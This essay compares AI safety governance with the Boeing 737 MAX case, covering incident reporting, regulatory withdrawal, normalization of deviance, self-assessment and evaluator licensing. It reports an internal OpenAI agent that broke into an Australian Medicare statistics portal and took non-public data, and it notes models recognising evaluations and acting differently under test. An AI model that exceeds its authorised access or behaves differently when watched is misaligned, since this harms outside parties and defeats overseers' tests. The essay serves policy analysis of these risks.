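Pilots needed to know about MCAS because they had to stop it when it failed. With AI, the people who have to act may not be users at all. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, failed, and turned to another. It broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and took both public and non-public data. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament:

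| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | by 12 August | at most 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | at least 29 |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which helps explain the first delay. It is harder to explain why, after recording a break-in at a government agency, the company took at least four more weeks to send a warning. It emailed the warning to an address meant for tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing.

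Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the incident's direct effects were minor but called it "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government now wants penalties for companies that do not report cyber security incidents quickly.

A reporting deadline would have solved only part of this problem. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of discovery, Services Australia would have heard at least two weeks earlier, but the delay before discovery would have been the same. Australia's own handling took up the last nine days. Better monitoring might have saved more time than faster reporting. California's 15-day rule might not have applied even to a comparable breach in California, because its definition of a critical incident mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk.

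The laws do more for customers. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, providers will have to give instructions on known risks and human supervision to the organisations that use their systems. A bank that buys credit-scoring software will get these instructions, but an applicant the software misjudges will not, nor will the owner of a website that an AI agent attacks.

### Withdrawing approval

Under the EU Act, national authorities can order a provider to correct a high-risk system or take it off the market, and a notified body can suspend a certificate. These powers will be untested until the high-risk rules begin to apply. California does not approve AI systems, so it has no approval to withdraw, but it can fine a developer that breaks the law.

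Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model, but the MAX case suggests that its test is too strict. The 15 or so further crashes that FAA staff predicted after Lion Air 610 were a serious danger, but spread over decades, and a lawyer for Boeing could have argued that no particular crash was imminent. If the FAA had needed to prove an imminent catastrophe to a court, it would have had trouble grounding the aircraft before the second crash. (In fact it had much wider powers and still waited, so a broad power is no guarantee either.)

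Withdrawal also works less well for some AI systems than for aircraft. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies, so almost all the useful checking has to happen before release. When a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can switch it off within minutes, faster than any airline can land its fleet.

### Comparisons that others have drawn

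Researchers have already compared AI companies with Boeing. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, use an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. An organisation breaks a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions the breach becomes the new norm. Competent people can do this without anyone intending harm. The paper examines *Challenger*, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and finds four conditions in them:

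- pressure to produce quickly
- false assurance from earlier success
- an organisational structure that keeps information from those who need it
- oversight that loses its independence

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four now exist in AI development, and that self-assessment repeats the "self-certification" behind the MAX crashes. The comparison is slightly unfair to Boeing, because the FAA had to approve the MAX, whereas a developer in California can release a model without a regulator's approval.

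There is good evidence of how the four conditions can lead to disaster, but only weak evidence of how often they do. As the paper acknowledges, all three of its cases ended in disaster, and organisations that avoid accidents may face the same pressures. If 90 per cent of organisations heading for disaster showed the four conditions, and 80 per cent of other organisations did too, finding them at an AI company would raise the odds of a disaster by only an eighth (0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125). The true figures might be much further apart, but three cases that all ended in disaster are not enough to estimate them.

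The MAX also fits the theory less neatly than *Challenger* does. NASA's engineers had watched seals erode on flight after flight, but the MAX had been in service for less than two years before Lion Air 610, and few people had seen any sign of trouble with MCAS. The idea that past success gives false assurance fits the assumptions about pilots better, since manufacturers had used a three-second delay, which dates from 1968, during decades of mostly safe flying.

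Barkett and colleagues propose a way to test whether AI companies are learning or normalising deviance. If they are learning, revisions of their safety policies should follow new safety information. If they are normalising deviance, revisions should become more permissive and follow moves by competitors. A single revision can be hard to classify. Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's latest safety policy had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Both explanations fit the same text, so the test needs many revisions with accurate dates.

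Elizabeth Bondi-Kelly and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere had earlier compared AI in health care to aviation in the 1920s, in a paper that Ouyang describes in *Stratospheric safety standards*. The United States recorded 51 fatal aviation accidents in 1929, a rate that would mean about 7,000 a year with today's traffic. The researchers propose an independent body like the NTSB to audit health AI that malfunctions, and training for doctors modelled on pilot training. They also want limited immunity for people who report unsafe tools, just as American pilots can keep their licences after reporting an unintentional mistake.

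The historical comparison shows that a dangerous industry can become very safe, but not which measures made it so, and the researchers have not tested their proposals in hospitals. Limited immunity has the strongest case, because clinicians already hesitate to report errors for fear of punishment. For an NTSB for hospitals, it can be hard to tell whether a bad software recommendation changed the outcome, because patients are already ill. Crash investigators rarely have this problem. The researchers also note that Congress took decades to set up separate American bodies for investigation and enforcement.

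### How far the analogy with aviation holds

Aviation standards require that a catastrophic failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers broadly agree on how to show this by combining the failure rates of parts. AI has no comparable target and no list of parts from which to calculate a failure rate.

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how much an incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The first search found three incidents in roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have reached the internet, or about 1 in 47,000. After the fourth incident, the company widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which makes 4 in 481 million, or about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower only because most of the added transcripts came from situations in which a break-in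 was unlikely or impossible. Anthropic did not present its results as a rate, but no standard would forbid a developer from doing so to produce a reassuring number. Boeing relaxed its target for a hazardous MCAS failure a thousandfold in a similar way.

This weakens the case for giving AI models anything like a type certificate, because a certificate of compliance means little without an agreed standard. It also adds to the case for publishing the assumptions behind a safety argument, since without a standard outsiders can judge only the reasoning.

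Aircraft designs also change much less often than AI models. The MAX took about five years to certify, and most 737s fly for decades with few changes to their controls, while an AI developer may replace a model within months. Approving each version once and leaving it alone would not work at that speed. Even in the MAX's slow development, MCAS went wrong through a late change, so reassessing the relevant parts of a system after each change is more important when changes are frequent. Long records of safe use are also less informative for AI systems, since most of the use will have been of earlier versions.

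MCAS had one job, and its designers could list the ways it might fail. People use a general-purpose AI model for tasks as varied as writing letters, planning a diet and running a company's software, and its developer cannot foresee every use. A function-by-function hazard assessment therefore cannot be complete. Instructions for users would also be incomplete. The essential facts about MCAS would have fitted into fewer than 50 words, but no paragraph of that length could cover everything that might go wrong with a chatbot. An organisation that uses a model for a single task, such as sorting insurance claims, is in a position closer to an airline's, and an assessment of that use could be much more specific.

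Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic lists, as one limit of its own assessment, that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. The closest parallel in the MAX case is a whistleblower's allegation that Boeing officials had coached FAA pilots before a simulator test of reaction times. Test results are weaker evidence about such models than about aircraft parts, which do not change their behaviour when inspected. This is a reason to want evaluators who design their own tests and can see how the developer trained and monitored the model.

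Of all the lessons from aviation, independent accident investigation perhaps has the most to offer AI, because it depends least on stable designs or numerical standards. The Indonesian investigators could recover the flight recorder from the sea and read it themselves, and the NTSB can demand evidence by law. AI developers keep records that are in some ways better than a flight recorder's, since a transcript shows each step an agent took. But the developers own those records, and METR investigated the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI invited it. An investigator needs access that the company cannot refuse, but it does not need the power to ban a product. The NTSB has been effective for decades even though it can only recommend changes.

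### Self-assessment, licensing and informed users

The best argument for self-assessment is that developers know their systems and can act quickly. When Anthropic widened its search, it had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. A small non-profit organisation could hardly have done that, least of all for several companies at once. Expertise also develops mainly where the models are built, as Barkett and colleagues point out, and the FAA gives the same reason for delegating work to manufacturers. Self-assessment is cheap, too. A small company selling an exam-marking tool might not be able to afford a notified body each time it made a substantial change.

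These advantages are greatest when a failure is mild and somebody will notice it. The EU's internal-control route covers some uses where failures can go unnoticed. If software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never find out why, so the errors produce few complaints and the provider has little evidence against its own assessment. Self-assessment is weakest for the most capable models, because a single mistake could harm people who have no dealings with the company and the developer is under the most pressure to release.

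Licensing would address two of Gyges's complaints about METR. A licence could require evaluators to be competent and free of financial or close personal ties to the companies they assess, and the licensing body could remove evaluators that fell short. The body would have to settle awkward cases, such as whether a consulting firm that earns money helping clients adopt AI may assess the companies that make it. Anthropic already holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess, but it currently chooses which organisations qualify.

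The main practical obstacle is finding qualified testers. Information Age reported that when Australia announced its plans, Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where they would come from. Strict licensing could leave a handful of approved firms with more work than they could do, much like the FAA's Boeing office. Legislation could also lock in today's test methods while researchers still disagree about which of them work.

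Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, developers would choose among licensed regulators. This might bring in more people and better methods, but it would also tempt regulators to compete by being lenient, so the government would have to check their results. A licence also adds little if its holder cannot refuse approval. Boeing's unit members had official status but still could not get proper answers to their questions about MCAS.

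The third approach is to give users more information and let them judge. It suits organisations that use AI for a defined purpose, because they can test a model on their own work and watch for changes when the developer updates it. They need to know which version they have, what it does badly and what their own staff must do when it fails. Published evidence also lets rival researchers, journalists and customers look for mistakes an evaluator missed. If Anthropic had published the examples it withheld from its August report, many readers could have formed their own view of its monitoring.

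Most individuals have neither the time nor the skill to do this, and some information would help attackers or competitors more than users. Better information also cannot protect people who never chose to rely on a system. Services Australia, for example, had not assessed the agent that entered its portal and had no say in whether the agent was used.
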